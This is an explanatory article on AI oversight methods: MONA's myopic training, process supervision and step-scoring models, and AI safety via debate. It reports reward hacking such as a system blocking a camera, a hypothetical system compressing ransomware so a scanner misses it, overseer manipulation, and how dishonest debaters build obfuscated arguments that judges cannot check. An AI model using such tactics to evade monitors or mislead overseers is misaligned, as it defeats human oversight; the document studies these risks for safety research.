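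The best system trained this way never hacked the reward, but it behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath used between 768 and 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and ran most settings only once. He points out that a system that fails at nearly everything has no chance to hack, so the result doesn't show that learned approval is safe. His approval model also needed examples of hacks to learn from, while MONA is meant for cases where overseers can't recognise them. Heath did not test approval based on finishing the task in a simulator, so apart from the frozen-copy experiment, the order of the list is based mostly on argument.

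### How far ahead training should look

Developers can also use what Farquhar and colleagues call M-step myopia, a method between MONA and ordinary reinforcement learning. Training counts the rewards for the next M steps and relies on the overseer's approval for everything after that. A larger M lets the system discover more for itself, including more reward hacks.

In Camera Dropbox, the system started to block the camera once the training horizon was long enough for this to increase its reward. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, the system needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but it still began hacking at about the same horizon as before. The range of safe and useful horizons therefore shrank but didn't disappear. Lindner told Filan that the errors did much less harm than he had expected.

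Lindner also called random error fairly benign. Random errors make overseers overrate some actions and underrate others, but overseers who can't see the point of an unfamiliar action will underrate it every time. He thinks a longer horizon could correct some consistent errors too, and that people may correct themselves when a system shows them what they missed. He considers it an open question whether some consistent human error would lead overseers to reward preparations for a hack.

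A longer horizon doesn't always produce better results. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. A system that looks one step ahead takes the first path, because 1 is more than −1, and ends up with 91. A system that looks two steps ahead compares totals of −9 and 9, takes the second path and ends up with −91. A system that looks three steps ahead takes the first path. Because of examples like this, Farquhar and colleagues could not prove in general that shortening the horizon makes a system safer or that lengthening it makes a system more capable.

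Developers must also decide how much a system may do in a single step. Lindner suggests using the longest step in which the system couldn't cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't undo. For example, the overseer might let a system do research for an hour and rate its approach, rather than let it work for a day and rate the result. A longer step lets the system show more of an unfamiliar plan before the overseer judges it, but also gives it more opportunity for a single-step hack.

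### Move 37 under MONA

Farquhar and colleagues say that MONA would make a move like Move 37 difficult and perhaps impossible to learn, because the foresight behind it surprised human players. The blog post suggests that a system trained with MONA could still think of a new strategy and explain why it would work. In the terms used earlier, the system could still learn recognisable actions and many demonstrable ones, but not opaque ones.

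As the first section described, Filan doubted that Move 37 was beyond the understanding of top professionals. Lindner deferred to him on Go but still expected a single human expert to give the move a low value, because it was so unlike human play. He thought a team of experts who debated the move at length might rate it higher. He accepted that MONA would miss some exceptionally good moves, but thought it could still produce a program well above human level, because people judge moves much better than they invent them.

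The time an overseer has can matter a lot, as in this invented example from the game of Go. Black can play either a shoulder hit or an ordinary move that everyone thinks gives Black a 50 percent chance of winning. The overseer, a strong amateur, rates both moves.

At a glance, the amateur sees two answers to the shoulder hit. The obvious one takes territory and seems to leave Black with a 40 percent chance of winning, while a quieter one leaves 54 percent. White will pick the answer that is worse for Black, so the amateur rates the shoulder hit at 40 percent.

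The amateur then looks further ahead and finds a strong reply to the obvious answer, which raises Black's chance after that answer to 58 percent. White now does better with the quiet answer, so the shoulder hit gives Black a 54 percent chance.

| | Ordinary move | Shoulder hit |
|---|---|---|
| Amateur's rating at a glance | 50% | 40% |
| Amateur's rating after looking ahead | 50% | 54% |
| Share of games won when a strong program plays on | 50% | 55% |

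Ordinary reinforcement learning would teach the program the shoulder hit in either case, because the program learns from the games it wins. MONA would teach it the ordinary move if the amateur rated at a glance, and the shoulder hit if the amateur looked ahead. Looking ahead can also mislead the amateur. If White had another answer that left Black with only 30 percent, and the amateur missed it, 54 percent would be far too high and the amateur would have given a false approval.

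Filan proposed measuring how much MONA limits performance by training a real Go program, something like AlphaGo. A program of about 5-dan amateur strength, which is good but much weaker than a professional, would supply the approval, and developers would see how much stronger than 5-dan the trained program became. In another version, the weaker program could look some moves ahead before rating a move. Lindner called it a great proposal and noted that open-source versions of AlphaGo exist. Filan suggested that a graduate student could do it, although it would take a lot of computing power. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment.

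The result would depend on what the weaker program estimates. If it estimates how often it would win if it took over after each move, the theorem about experts applies, and the trained program should be at least as strong as its overseer. But a move that works only if brilliant play follows would get a low rating, because the overseer wouldn't find that play. Move 37 may be an example, because a 5-dan player who took over might never have used the stone. If the weaker program instead estimates how often a much stronger player would win, it has to judge play it couldn't produce.

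The test would also measure only one side of the trade-off. A Go program doesn't need MONA to keep it from hacking its reward, so the experiment could show how many good moves the program loses by relying on approval, but not how many harmful actions approval prevents in work where success is hard to define.

Overseers may also reject actions like Move 37 on purpose. One commenter on the blog post proposed that human raters should mark down any leap in a system's reasoning that they don't understand, even if it is correct, and prefer several smaller steps that each make sense and reach the same conclusion. This loses little if the system can break its reasoning into such steps. If it can't, Christiano's objection to rejecting whatever an overseer doesn't understand applies.

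### Ngo's objection to myopic training

In 2020, before MONA had its name, the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued that myopic training doesn't remove the reward for long-term manipulation. Overseers may approve an action because of the outcome they imagine, and they can misjudge that outcome. In his example, as Filan retells it, an AI system writes the first paragraph of a book. The overseer imagines the finished book, which is propaganda for AI, but fails to recognise it as propaganda or expects it to sell well. The overseer then approves the first paragraph, rewarding the first step of a plan they would have rejected if they had understood it.

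Lindner agrees that a system that behaved like this could get the highest possible reward under MONA, but he thinks training is unlikely to produce one. Training changes a system a little at a time, and he expects overseers to penalize the odd-looking early steps of such a plan, as they would with other hacks. He thinks Ngo assumes a system that already plans far ahead and wants to deceive its overseers.

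Filan wasn't convinced that the argument needs this assumption. He imagined a system that makes chemicals and happens to produce a slightly toxic one that makes the overseer feel good. The overseer foresees approving it later, takes this as a good sign and approves it now. Training then pushes the system towards stronger versions of the chemical. Filan admitted that the story was unrealistic, and Lindner said he knew of no reason it couldn't happen. They disagree about how often real overseers would make this kind of mistake.

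Filan concluded from this that the overseers at risk are those who can tell that an action will succeed but not that it will succeed by bad means. Overseers who can't foresee that an action will lead to a high reward won't approve it for the reward, and those who foresee both the reward and the bad means will disapprove. Lindner thinks a person who thinks a plan through will rarely foresee its success without also seeing the bad means, though he accepts that a prediction market could produce this combination.

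Filan suggested a more ordinary case, in which a system proposes to set up a company or run another program to pursue some goal. The overseer can check that the goal is good and that the plan will probably achieve it, but can't foresee how. Lindner replied that this overseer has in effect let the outcome influence the approval. He said that developers have to design the approval to avoid this, and that his team had no general way to do so.

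An overseer could avoid rejecting the particle accelerator by relying on a forecast that it will work, without understanding the physics. But the overseer would then be in the position Filan identified, able to foresee success but not how it comes about. MONA is safest when overseers approve only plans whose workings they understand, which also leads them to reject good plans that are beyond their understanding.

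Another part of the objection is that a trained system may think about the long term even if its training considered only one step at a time. Farquhar and colleagues credit discussions such as Ngo's for the concern that a system might reason about its own goals and then take a single action that commits its later selves to pursuing them. MONA doesn't reward this, but a system that does well in training may do it anyway. They don't think this is inevitable, but they don't guarantee that it won't happen.

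### Use since the paper

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought those systems could do only limited harm and that developers could still find and correct most reward hacking. They advised improving monitoring first, except in cases where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable and developers didn't trust their monitor to catch them all.

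They also describe a case in which monitoring would no longer be enough. Suppose developers train a system to make money using a computer, and it discovers that it can send ransomware, which locks people's files until they pay. A scanner catches the malicious code, and the developers penalise the system. Ordinary reinforcement learning might then teach it to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code wouldn't earn any more approval than leaving it uncompressed, even if the overseer had never thought about compression.

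A commenter on the blog post asked why AI companies weren't already using MONA if it worked. Shah, who works at one, declined to speculate about companies. He said that developers should expect MONA to lower the reward they observe, and that there was little serious reward hacking to prevent at the time. Lindner told Filan that training a chatbot on human ratings is already a form of MONA, because developers usually reward one response at a time and don't pass later rewards back to earlier responses. MONA would differ more from existing practice on long tasks, such as research or computer use, where developers reward the final result.

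No developer appears to have reported using MONA to train a released system on such tasks. Shah wrote that the core team had moved on to other work and that he hoped others would continue the work on MONA. Heath's pilot seems to be the only published experiment that builds directly on theirs. Lindner most wanted to see MONA tested in a realistic setting. His team had tried more complex tasks at first, but their language models at the time explored too few sensible strategies for reinforcement learning to improve them, with or without MONA. By the time he spoke to Filan, he expected such experiments to be much easier.

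## Judging each step of the work

MONA's overseers rate each step by how useful it looks for the rest of the task. Researchers often call this process supervision or process-based oversight, which means judging the steps a system takes to reach a result, not only the result. They also use these terms for a more common practice, in which people or models mark each line of a solution, usually in mathematics, as correct or incorrect. Someone checking lines should pass a correct step however odd it looks, while overseers under safety proposals such as MONA can deliberately reject it.

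### Two practices with one name

OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* defines process supervision as feedback on each step of a chain of thought, the reasoning a language model writes out before its answer. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result. Since people can't read every solution, developers usually train a second model, called a process reward model, on labelled steps and use it to score new ones.

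*The spectrum* (2022), by the nonprofit research organisation Ought, uses the term more broadly. It contrasts trusting a system because it has worked before with trusting it because you understand its parts. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying them, not because they had watched similar telescopes succeed. To build AI systems that people can trust in the second way, designers would split a long task into short ones that each make sense alone, and train the system on human examples and feedback for each. A system asked whether iron supplements would help someone might clarify the question, search for studies, check each one for relevance and bias, and summarise those that passed.

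Ought expected that judging each step would let developers train systems for work whose results arrive too late to learn from, such as forecasts over several decades. It also expected that systems would have no measure of outcomes to game.

*Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, describes a third version, which he learned of from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the funder Open Philanthropy. In this version, the system's thinking can be completely unreadable, but the system can't reach the internet or talk to anyone while it thinks. It might think for five hours and then propose to send a certain email. Overseers audit a sample of such proposals before anyone carries them out. Training then adjusts only the thinking that led to the audited proposal.

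When Farquhar and colleagues published their blog post on MONA, Byrnes asked in the comments whether it was the same idea as process supervision. The paper had confused him because it treated process supervision as something different and cited two papers on mathematics. Shah replied that it was the same idea, and that he had got it from Christiano or Christiano's blog posts, and also from Jonathan Uesato, the lead author of one of the mathematics papers. Byrnes suggested that those papers were about making systems more capable, and that some of their methods still passed rewards back to earlier steps. Shah said that one purpose of the MONA paper was to separate MONA's safety benefits from other things that people call process supervision.

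Another commenter asked whether MONA simply meant using feedback on the process and none on outcomes. Shah answered that it also meant not passing rewards back in time, which is a largely separate choice. The two choices give four combinations:

| | Training credits only the current step | Training also credits earlier steps |
|---|---|---|
| **Feedback on the step** | MONA's approval | Step scores added up over a whole solution |
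| **Feedback on the result** | The loan decision in MONA's second step | AlphaGo's wins |

A developer who scores every step but counts later scores toward earlier steps still gives the system a reason to use early steps to set up high scores later. Scoring every step therefore doesn't provide MONA's protection by itself.

### An unfamiliar proof made of familiar steps

Overseers can understand every step of a proof and still not see its purpose. One example is the short proof that n⁴ + 4 is never prime when n is a whole number greater than 1.

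1. n⁴ + 4 = n⁴ + 4n² + 4 − 4n²
2. This equals (n² + 2)² − (2n)².
3. This equals (n² + 2n + 2)(n² − 2n + 2).
4. Both brackets are greater than 1, so n⁴ + 4 is a product of two smaller numbers and can't be prime.

For n = 3, the brackets are 17 and 5, and their product is 85. Anyone who remembers school algebra can check each line, though the combination of steps is unfamiliar. The first line looks pointless because it adds 4n² and immediately subtracts it. Its purpose becomes clear only in the next two lines.

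A second proof starts with n⁴ + 4 = (n² + 2i)(n² − 2i), where i is the imaginary unit (i² = −1). It splits each bracket into two factors and regroups the four factors into the same two brackets as in the first proof. An overseer who has never seen i can't tell whether even the first line is correct.

How the overseer treats the two opening lines depends on the question they ask:

| Question | Adding and subtracting 4n² | Using i |
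|---|---|---|
| Is the step correct? | Yes | Can't tell |
| Does it look useful? | No, unless the overseer looks two lines ahead | Can't tell |
| Can the overseer follow it? | The algebra, but not the purpose | No |

So an overseer who checks only correctness judges the first proof accurately, but one who rates usefulness at a glance may wrongly reject it. Both overseers have trouble with the second proof.

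A system could also use i to discover the two brackets and then hand over the first proof. Karnofsky's version of process supervision allows this, because it judges the proposal and not the thinking behind it. People then can't follow the discovery, but they lose nothing by insisting on a result they can follow.

An overseer can check a mathematical proof one step at a time, because correct steps always lead to a correct conclusion. In other kinds of work, steps that each look acceptable can add up to something harmful. A program may legitimately read customer records, compress a file or send a file to another computer, but a program that does all three in a row may be stealing the records. An overseer who judges each action alone would approve the theft, so overseers need to see the earlier steps and consider what the sequence could lead to.

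### Early results in mathematics

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman, Kumar and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind compared feedback on final answers with feedback on each reasoning step, using the grade-school word problems in GSM8K. Feedback on final answers alone produced about as many correct answers and needed less labelling. But a system can reach a correct answer by bad reasoning, and feedback on steps helped reduce this. The best methods lowered the rate of wrong answers from the previous best of 16.8 percent to 12.7 percent. Among solutions with a correct answer, the share with faulty reasoning fell from 14.0 to 3.4 percent. Human step labels weren't strictly necessary for this improvement in reasoning, because a reward model trained only on final answers also learned to give higher scores to sound steps.

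In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju, Burda and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI used harder competition problems. They collected about 800,000 human labels for steps in 75,000 solutions and trained a step-scoring model on the labels. A language model then wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 test problems, and the step-scoring model chose one. The chosen solution was correct for 78.2 percent of the problems, compared with 72.4 percent when a model trained on final answers made the choice and 69.6 percent when the most common answer was used.

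These labels measured more than correctness. Labellers could mark a step negative because it was unreasonable, and neutral if it was valid but a poor suggestion. A labeller might well have given a neutral label to the line that adds and subtracts 4n². OpenAI did try to avoid steering labellers towards one approach, by showing them the correct final answer but no reference solution.

Lightman and colleagues scored a whole solution by multiplying the estimated chances that each step was correct, so a single odd-looking step can sharply lower the solution's score. Ten steps that each score 0.95 give a solution score of about 0.60, but if one of them scores 0.3 instead, the solution score falls to about 0.19.

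OpenAI also claims that process supervision has a safety benefit because it directly trains a model to reason in ways that people endorse. The experiment didn't test this, because Lightman and colleagues used the scores only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the language model that wrote them.

### How step-scoring models go wrong

A later paper, *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), defines a wrong step more strictly, as one whose conclusion is false or doesn't follow from what came before. Because later steps inherit an error, the paper labels the solution so far instead of each step alone. The label yₜ is 1 if the first t steps contain an error and 0 if they don't, so yₜ₊₁ ≥ yₜ. The definition of a wrong step doesn't penalize unusual steps, so any false rejection would be the model's error and not a result of its instructions.

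Some step-scoring models instead predict whether a partial solution will end in a correct answer. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) points out that researchers sometimes call these process reward models too. To label steps for such a model automatically, developers can have a language model finish the solution many times from a given step and count how often it reaches the correct answer.

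This method can penalise a correct step that the language model doesn't know how to use. Suppose a model solves the n⁴ + 4 problem 4 times out of 10 from the start. Given the first line of the proof, it succeeds only 2 times out of 10, because it usually cancels the two new terms and ends up where it began. The line therefore gets a low score although it is correct. A stronger model that recognised the difference of two squares might succeed 9 times out of 10 from the same line. Conversely, a wrong step gets a high score if the model often recovers from it.

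*The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, found that labels of this kind produced worse step-scoring models than labels from people or from a language model acting as a judge. The team then combined the automatic method with a language-model judge and kept only the examples on which they agreed. This makes the labels more accurate, but it could also remove unusual steps, since two judges are most likely to disagree about those.

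The best-documented error is approving a wrong step. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that step-scoring models of several designs often give high scores to steps that are plausible but wrong. It attributes this partly to the training data, which contains far more correct steps than incorrect ones because even a failed solution usually has many correct steps before its first mistake. A model that relies on plausibility might also underrate correct steps that look implausible, but the paper does not establish this.

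Existing tests don't show whether step-scoring models mark down good but unusual reasoning. Most of the mathematical ones require a model to find the first mistake in a solution, according to the survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025). PRMBench goes further and sorts errors into types. One part of it also checks whether models accept several correct solutions to the same problem, but an alternative solution isn't necessarily a surprising one. No published test appears to compare scores for conventional and unconventional solutions of equal correctness and similar length. So far, the claim that these models penalize unusual reasoning rests on how they work, not on measured error rates.

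Training a system to get high step scores causes more serious trouble. In the experiments behind *Stop Summation* (2025), the step-scoring model scored some kinds of step, such as thinking about the problem, much higher than others. Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the scores of later steps, which widened the gap. The system learned to write more thinking steps and fewer that tried to solve anything. *Stop Summation* proposes valuing a solution by its lowest step score instead of the sum. The system then gains nothing by adding easy, high-scoring steps, but a single step that is scored too low can give a good solution a low value.

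A different accounting choice in the same experiments penalised solutions with more steps, even when their total reward was equal. The system eventually put everything into one step, so there were no separate steps to judge.

Other developers have had trouble making step scores work. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) describes attempts to divide reasoning by sentence, line and explicit markers, and to score the pieces with language models, fixed rules and measures of uncertainty. None of these attempts helped at any of three model sizes. The plausible scores each suited only one type of task, so a score for linear algebra was of little use for logic.

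The Chinese company DeepSeek gave similar reasons for setting aside step-scoring models while developing R1, its reasoning model released in January 2025. Its researchers found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to decide whether an intermediate step was correct. They also expected systems to exploit flaws in any learned step score, and retraining the scoring model would have made training more expensive. They still thought such models were useful for ranking finished answers. DeepSeek did not cite the rejection of good steps as a problem, so its decision is evidence that step scoring is difficult, but not that it suppresses original solutions.

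### Rejecting leaps on purpose

Some of the safety proposals turn down some correct steps by design. The commenter on the MONA post who wanted raters to mark down leaps they couldn't follow suggested showing a rater a problem, an intended solution, the system's reasoning so far and two possible next steps. The rater would choose the better step, weighing both progress and understandability. AI systems would then learn to predict these choices and use the predictions to judge reasoning too long for people to read.

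In the first proof, this policy adds almost no work. A system could jump straight from n⁴ + 4 to the two brackets, but lines 1 to 3 get there in steps that most people can check. Breaking up the second proof for someone who doesn't know what i is would require a short course on complex numbers. For physics that nobody has written down, as in Christiano's particle accelerator example, writing out the small steps might take a library of books.

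Showing raters the intended solution requires that someone has already solved the problem, and it may lead raters to prefer steps that resemble that solution. OpenAI withheld reference solutions from its labellers to avoid this bias.

The preference for small steps can also disappear when developers combine the scores. Suppose a leap scores 0.6 and each small step scores 0.95. If developers multiply the scores, as Lightman and colleagues did, five small steps have a combined score of about 0.77, which is higher than the leap's. Fifteen small steps have a combined score of about 0.46, which is lower, even though each step is easier to follow than the leap.

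Ought would apply the same kind of veto to the system's design. One part of the system might propose changing another only because the change improves the results. A third part would reject the change if it left the second without a role that made sense by itself. Ought accepts that this gives up performance. It writes that developers could almost always do better on any one measure by training the whole system for results, and that this approach had already beaten more structured systems in computer vision and language.

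Byrnes expects the loss to be much larger, perhaps so large that a highly capable system trained in this way couldn't do anything significant. In his example, an AI system designing an aeroplane proposes emailing the bolt supplier to ask what temperature it tempers its steel at. The question may be excellent, but an auditor who hasn't followed the project can't know that. Because the system's only goal is a high rating, the auditor would have to pick this email out from a thousand or a million similar proposals as the one that moves the project forward, not just find it acceptable.

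Requests for information are also hard for an auditor to judge. Suppose the system asks to buy a laser safety standard for $225 because it is unsure about a rule. The auditor can judge whether a person would be unsure, but not whether the system is. Training will therefore favour requests that look informative to the auditor over those that would resolve the system's confusion.

The aeroplane example is the weaker of the two, because a system aiming for a high rating has a reason to explain why the email matters, and an auditor with the project's records could check much of the explanation. The laser example is harder to answer, because the missing fact is about what the system itself knows, which records may not reveal. Byrnes also limits his conclusion. He assumes that future systems will learn roughly as a human brain does, warns that the argument may not apply to language models, and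 thinks that judging each step might not hinder the systems of his day and might even help them.

### What legible reasoning costs

Kirchner, Chen, Edwards and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI measured a loss of this kind in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*. A large language model wrote solutions to the same kind of grade-school problems that Uesato and colleagues had used, and a much smaller model judged whether they were correct. The large model earned reward for correct solutions that the small one accepted when it played a helpful role, and for wrong solutions that the small one accepted when it played a "sneaky" role. The small model then trained on both kinds of solution, and the cycle repeated.

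Over several rounds, the small model became harder to fool. People with little time also judged the helpful solutions more accurately, although no person had taken part in the training. The helpful model solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct, a loss the researchers called a legibility tax. But OpenAI reported that people with limited time made nearly twice as many mistakes when they checked solutions from a model trained only for correctness.

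The system lost some accuracy by writing solutions that a weaker reader could check. This happened on problems that any educated adult can solve, so the loss doesn't come from solutions being beyond human understanding. The experiment can't show how much larger the loss would be when people can't understand the best solution.

DeepSeek saw a smaller drop in performance from a milder requirement. An early version of R1, trained mainly on whether its answers were correct, mixed languages in its reasoning. Performance fell slightly when DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, but the company kept the reward because people found the reasoning easier to read. People may still be unable to follow the argument, even when it is all in one language.

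*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* proves that, under standard assumptions about coverage, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from steps. Coverage roughly means that the training data include enough of the situations that a good system would encounter. Where those assumptions hold and developers can check results, step labels are less necessary for making a system capable, and the case for them depends more on legibility and safety. The theorem is less reassuring about unfamiliar strategies, because existing data are least likely to cover them.

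Caleb Biddulph, a co-author of the MONA paper, has proposed "incremental steering", which rewards legibility without asking anyone whether a step is clear. A strong system writes one step, a weaker system that is no longer being trained finishes the task from there, and the result determines the strong system's reward. The strong system gains only from steps that the weaker one can use. In the discussion under the MONA post, Biddulph says that this ties training more closely to real results than MONA does, but needs more trials and might let the strong system manipulate the weaker one into a reward hack. Incremental steering would also reject the proof that uses i if the weaker system had never learned about complex numbers.

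Ought describes a compromise for an AI system that advises a business. Overseers first decide which actions look good in advance. A forecasting program that they don't understand then chooses among those that look about equally good. This recovers some of the lost performance, because the program can detect differences that the overseers miss. But it can't choose an action like Move 37 if the overseers have ruled it out.

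## Debate between two systems before a weaker judge

In debate, two AI systems argue about a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or another AI system, picks the winner. Only the winner earns a reward, so each system gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Overseers who would rule out an action like Move 37 might accept it if a debate showed them that it survives the strongest replies.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the scheme at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018) and explained it with Go. Suppose a novice asks AlphaZero, a successor of AlphaGo, for the best move in some position. The novice can't tell whether the answer is good, but a second copy of AlphaZero can reply with the best countermove it finds, and the two copies can play on until the game ends. The novice then only has to check that both copies followed the rules and count the score.

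### Why one line of play can stand for the rest

Whether a move is good depends on every reply to it, every answer to each reply, and so on. Even if each player had only ten sensible choices at every turn, the next ten moves could go in 10 billion ways. The novice sees only one of these sequences, but it is informative because the second copy is rewarded for winning and so plays the reply it rates as most damaging. If the second copy could find a refutation of the first move, the novice would see it played.

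Arguments in words can work the same way. In an example from Irving and colleagues, two systems named Alice and Bob advise someone on where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska. Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each of the last three statements changes the judge's preference. The debate should therefore continue until one system concedes that it can't change the judge's mind, even if the judge felt sure much earlier. The systems never need to compare beaches or temperatures. Alice would lose by switching to Hawaii halfway through, because Bob had already beaten Alaska.

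In this version both systems choose their own answers, which may be the same. Most experiments instead assign the wrong answer to one system, to see whether the other can win the debate.

One game settles the question only if both copies play perfectly. Otherwise, the first copy may choose a good move and lose because of a later mistake. Irving and colleagues point out that an amateur may easily see who won a game but have no idea which moves were errors.

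### What the comparison with PSPACE claims

Irving and colleagues used complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory it takes to solve problems, to work out which questions a weak judge could decide. They replaced the human judge with a program, H, that returns 1 for yes and 0 for no. H runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question q.

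| What the judge does | When the answer is yes | Problems this covers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers alone | H(q) = 1 | P |
| Checks one statement | ∃x: H(q, x) = 1 | NP |
| Hears a statement and a reply | ∃x ∀y: H(q, x, y) = 1 | Σ₂P |
| Hears many alternating statements | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ …: H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1 | PSPACE |

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". In the third row, the answer is yes if Alice can make a statement x that convinces the judge whatever Bob replies. PSPACE, in the last row, contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Irving and colleagues prove that, for any such problem, optimal debate before some polynomial-time judge gives the right answer.

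Counting prime numbers shows how this works. There are 168 primes up to 1,000, but suppose Alice claims 169. Bob asks for the count in each half of the range. Alice correctly gives 95 for the numbers up to 500, so she must claim 74 for the rest, though there are only 73. Bob challenges the upper half, and they divide it again. After at most ten divisions they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge has done some addition and tested one number instead of 1,000.

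The theorem depends on optimal play. Bob has to know which half contains the false count, and the proof allows both systems unlimited computing power to work out their best moves. Alice and Bob must also be about equally able, since a much stronger Alice could lie in ways that Bob couldn't refute. Developers can arrange this by having copies of one system debate each other. The judge also has to score the end of the debate correctly. Irving and colleagues present the result as an analogy and don't expect real systems to solve every problem in PSPACE.

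They also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a program trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few pixels. Two debaters saw the whole image. One named the correct digit and the other a false one, and they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The judge was right 59.4 percent of the time when it saw six random pixels and 88.9 percent of the time when the debaters chose the six. With four pixels, debate raised accuracy from 48.2 to 85.2 percent.

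Much of the gain came from making the liar commit to one wrong digit in advance. Without that commitment, the liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit, and the honest debater won only 74.4 percent of the six-pixel debates and 59.7 percent of the four-pixel ones. The judge also had an advantage that judges of verbal debates lack, because the debaters could not lie about a pixel.

### When the end point is a matter of judgment

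Most debates end with a statement that the judge has to believe or disbelieve, unlike a game of Go, which ends with a score. Irving and colleagues base the scheme on the claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", and they say that only experiments can show whether this is true when the judge is human.

The judge may be swayed by belief bias, people's tendency to rate an argument by whether they already accept its conclusion. This puts the system defending an unfamiliar action at a disadvantage. A correct argument may also rely on a premise that both systems accept but the judge doesn't. Irving and colleagues suggest taking a majority vote of several judges, training them, or finding out which questions they can't judge and leaving those out.

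A judge can sometimes check an argument without understanding its concepts. For example, the second proof about n⁴ + 4 in the previous section used the imaginary unit i, which an overseer might never have seen. If both systems agree that i² = −1, the overseer can use that rule to check the algebra without knowing what i is. In this way, debate can make an action demonstrable when a judge of single steps couldn't have evaluated it. Irving and colleagues imagine applying this procedure to a proof thousands of pages long, and expect readers to feel uneasy. A judge who follows only the form of an argument may miss a flaw in its content, and much human reasoning uses concepts that nobody can reduce to rules.

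The first serious tests with people were discouraging. *Writeup* describes debates that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues ran at OpenAI in the second half of 2019. They settled on short physics puzzles that their debaters understood well but that intelligent, attentive judges often got wrong. One puzzle was whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. Such puzzles are a fair model of unfamiliar actions because the correct answer can look wrong.

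The researchers wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90 percent of the time after at most ten minutes. Early free-text debates didn't work reliably even when capable, motivated judges spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters avoided questions, pretended not to understand them, or replied with questions of their own. They could also get the judge to see the problem through a misleading framework, in which individually true statements led to the wrong answer. Honest debaters who could only attack that framework tended to do badly.

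To stop this, the researchers made each round focus on a single disputed claim, as in the debate about primes. Dishonest debaters then exploited ambiguous words. One argued that when air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. The displacement increases only if "the iceberg" means the ice without the air, but an increase would make the water spill over only if it means the ice and the air together. The debater switched to whichever meaning answered the latest challenge.

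The researchers responded with cross-examination. When a system makes a statement, developers save a copy of the system, and its opponent can later ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy has no information about which part of the argument the debate has since turned to, so it can't choose whichever meaning would now help its side. In theory, cross-examination lets debate settle a larger class of problems than PSPACE. It also seemed to help in several practice debates, in which human teammates stood in for the saved copies.

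### A flaw that neither side can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described a problem that none of these rules solved. Suppose a system defends a strange action with an argument of, say, 1,000 steps, all of which must be correct. In one case, every step is correct. In the other, one step is wrong, and both systems know that the conclusion is false but can't tell where the mistake is.

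With the primes, Bob won by choosing the half that contained the false count. Here, an honest opponent doesn't know which half contains the error. If the opponent guesses at each choice, the debate ends at the flawed step once in 1,000 attempts. The other 999 times, the judge examines a correct step and sees no reason to doubt the argument.

| | The strange claim is correct | The strange claim is false |
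|---|---|---|
| The argument | 1,000 correct steps | 999 correct steps and 1 wrong one |
| The opponent's reply | There is a mistake, but I can't find it | There is a mistake, but I can't find it |
| Chance that a randomly chosen step is correct | 100% | 99.9% |

The judge hears the same reply in both cases, although the opponent is lying in the first and honest in the second. A judge who trusts any argument the opponent can't fault will wrongly approve the second claim, while one who distrusts long arguments will wrongly reject the first. Checking 100 random steps would give the judge only a 10 percent chance of finding the mistake in the second argument, and a 90 percent chance would require checking 900 steps, which is almost the whole argument.

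Barnes and Christiano call these obfuscated arguments, and show how to construct them. Suppose a debater wants to defend a false statement, F. The debater picks another statement, A, which has an even chance of being true, and claims both that A is true and that if A is true, then F is true. Exactly one of these claims is false, but a person who is unsure about A can't tell which. The debater can then use new statements to split each claim in the same way. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 claims, of which one is false.

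In an ordinary debate, the statements also have to sound relevant. The debater picks statements that would probably be true if the answer were right and would have about an even chance of being true if it were wrong. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, a debater could find such statements for every physics question they were studying.

Honest arguments for the same questions weren't obviously different. When the researchers had expanded less than half of two such arguments, each already had around 30 claims. A judge often needed to be at least 99 percent confident in a claim to decide correctly, and the researchers thought that was probably too much to expect.

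The honest side can still win if it convinces the judge that the opponent would have found any mistake in its argument. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a very large number that is known not to be prime although its factors are unknown. An honest debater can prove that a standard test for primes works and report that the number failed it. A dishonest debater can claim that the number has no prime factor below some value X and none above it. Nobody can say which claim is false without finding a factor. But the honest debater could probably explain that finding factors is much harder than checking the proof, so the opponent's failure to find a mistake in the proof is stronger evidence than the honest debater's failure to find a factor.

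A debater will find it harder to convince a weaker judge when its confidence comes from experience. A physicist may have solved enough problems to sense that one approach will work and another will become messy, without being able to justify this to a beginner. Barnes and Christiano think experts can reasonably be 90 percent confident in their answers to many more questions than they could answer with a written argument that a layperson could check. Debate is suited to checking step-by-step reasoning, so the judge may reject a correct action that a system recognises in some other way.

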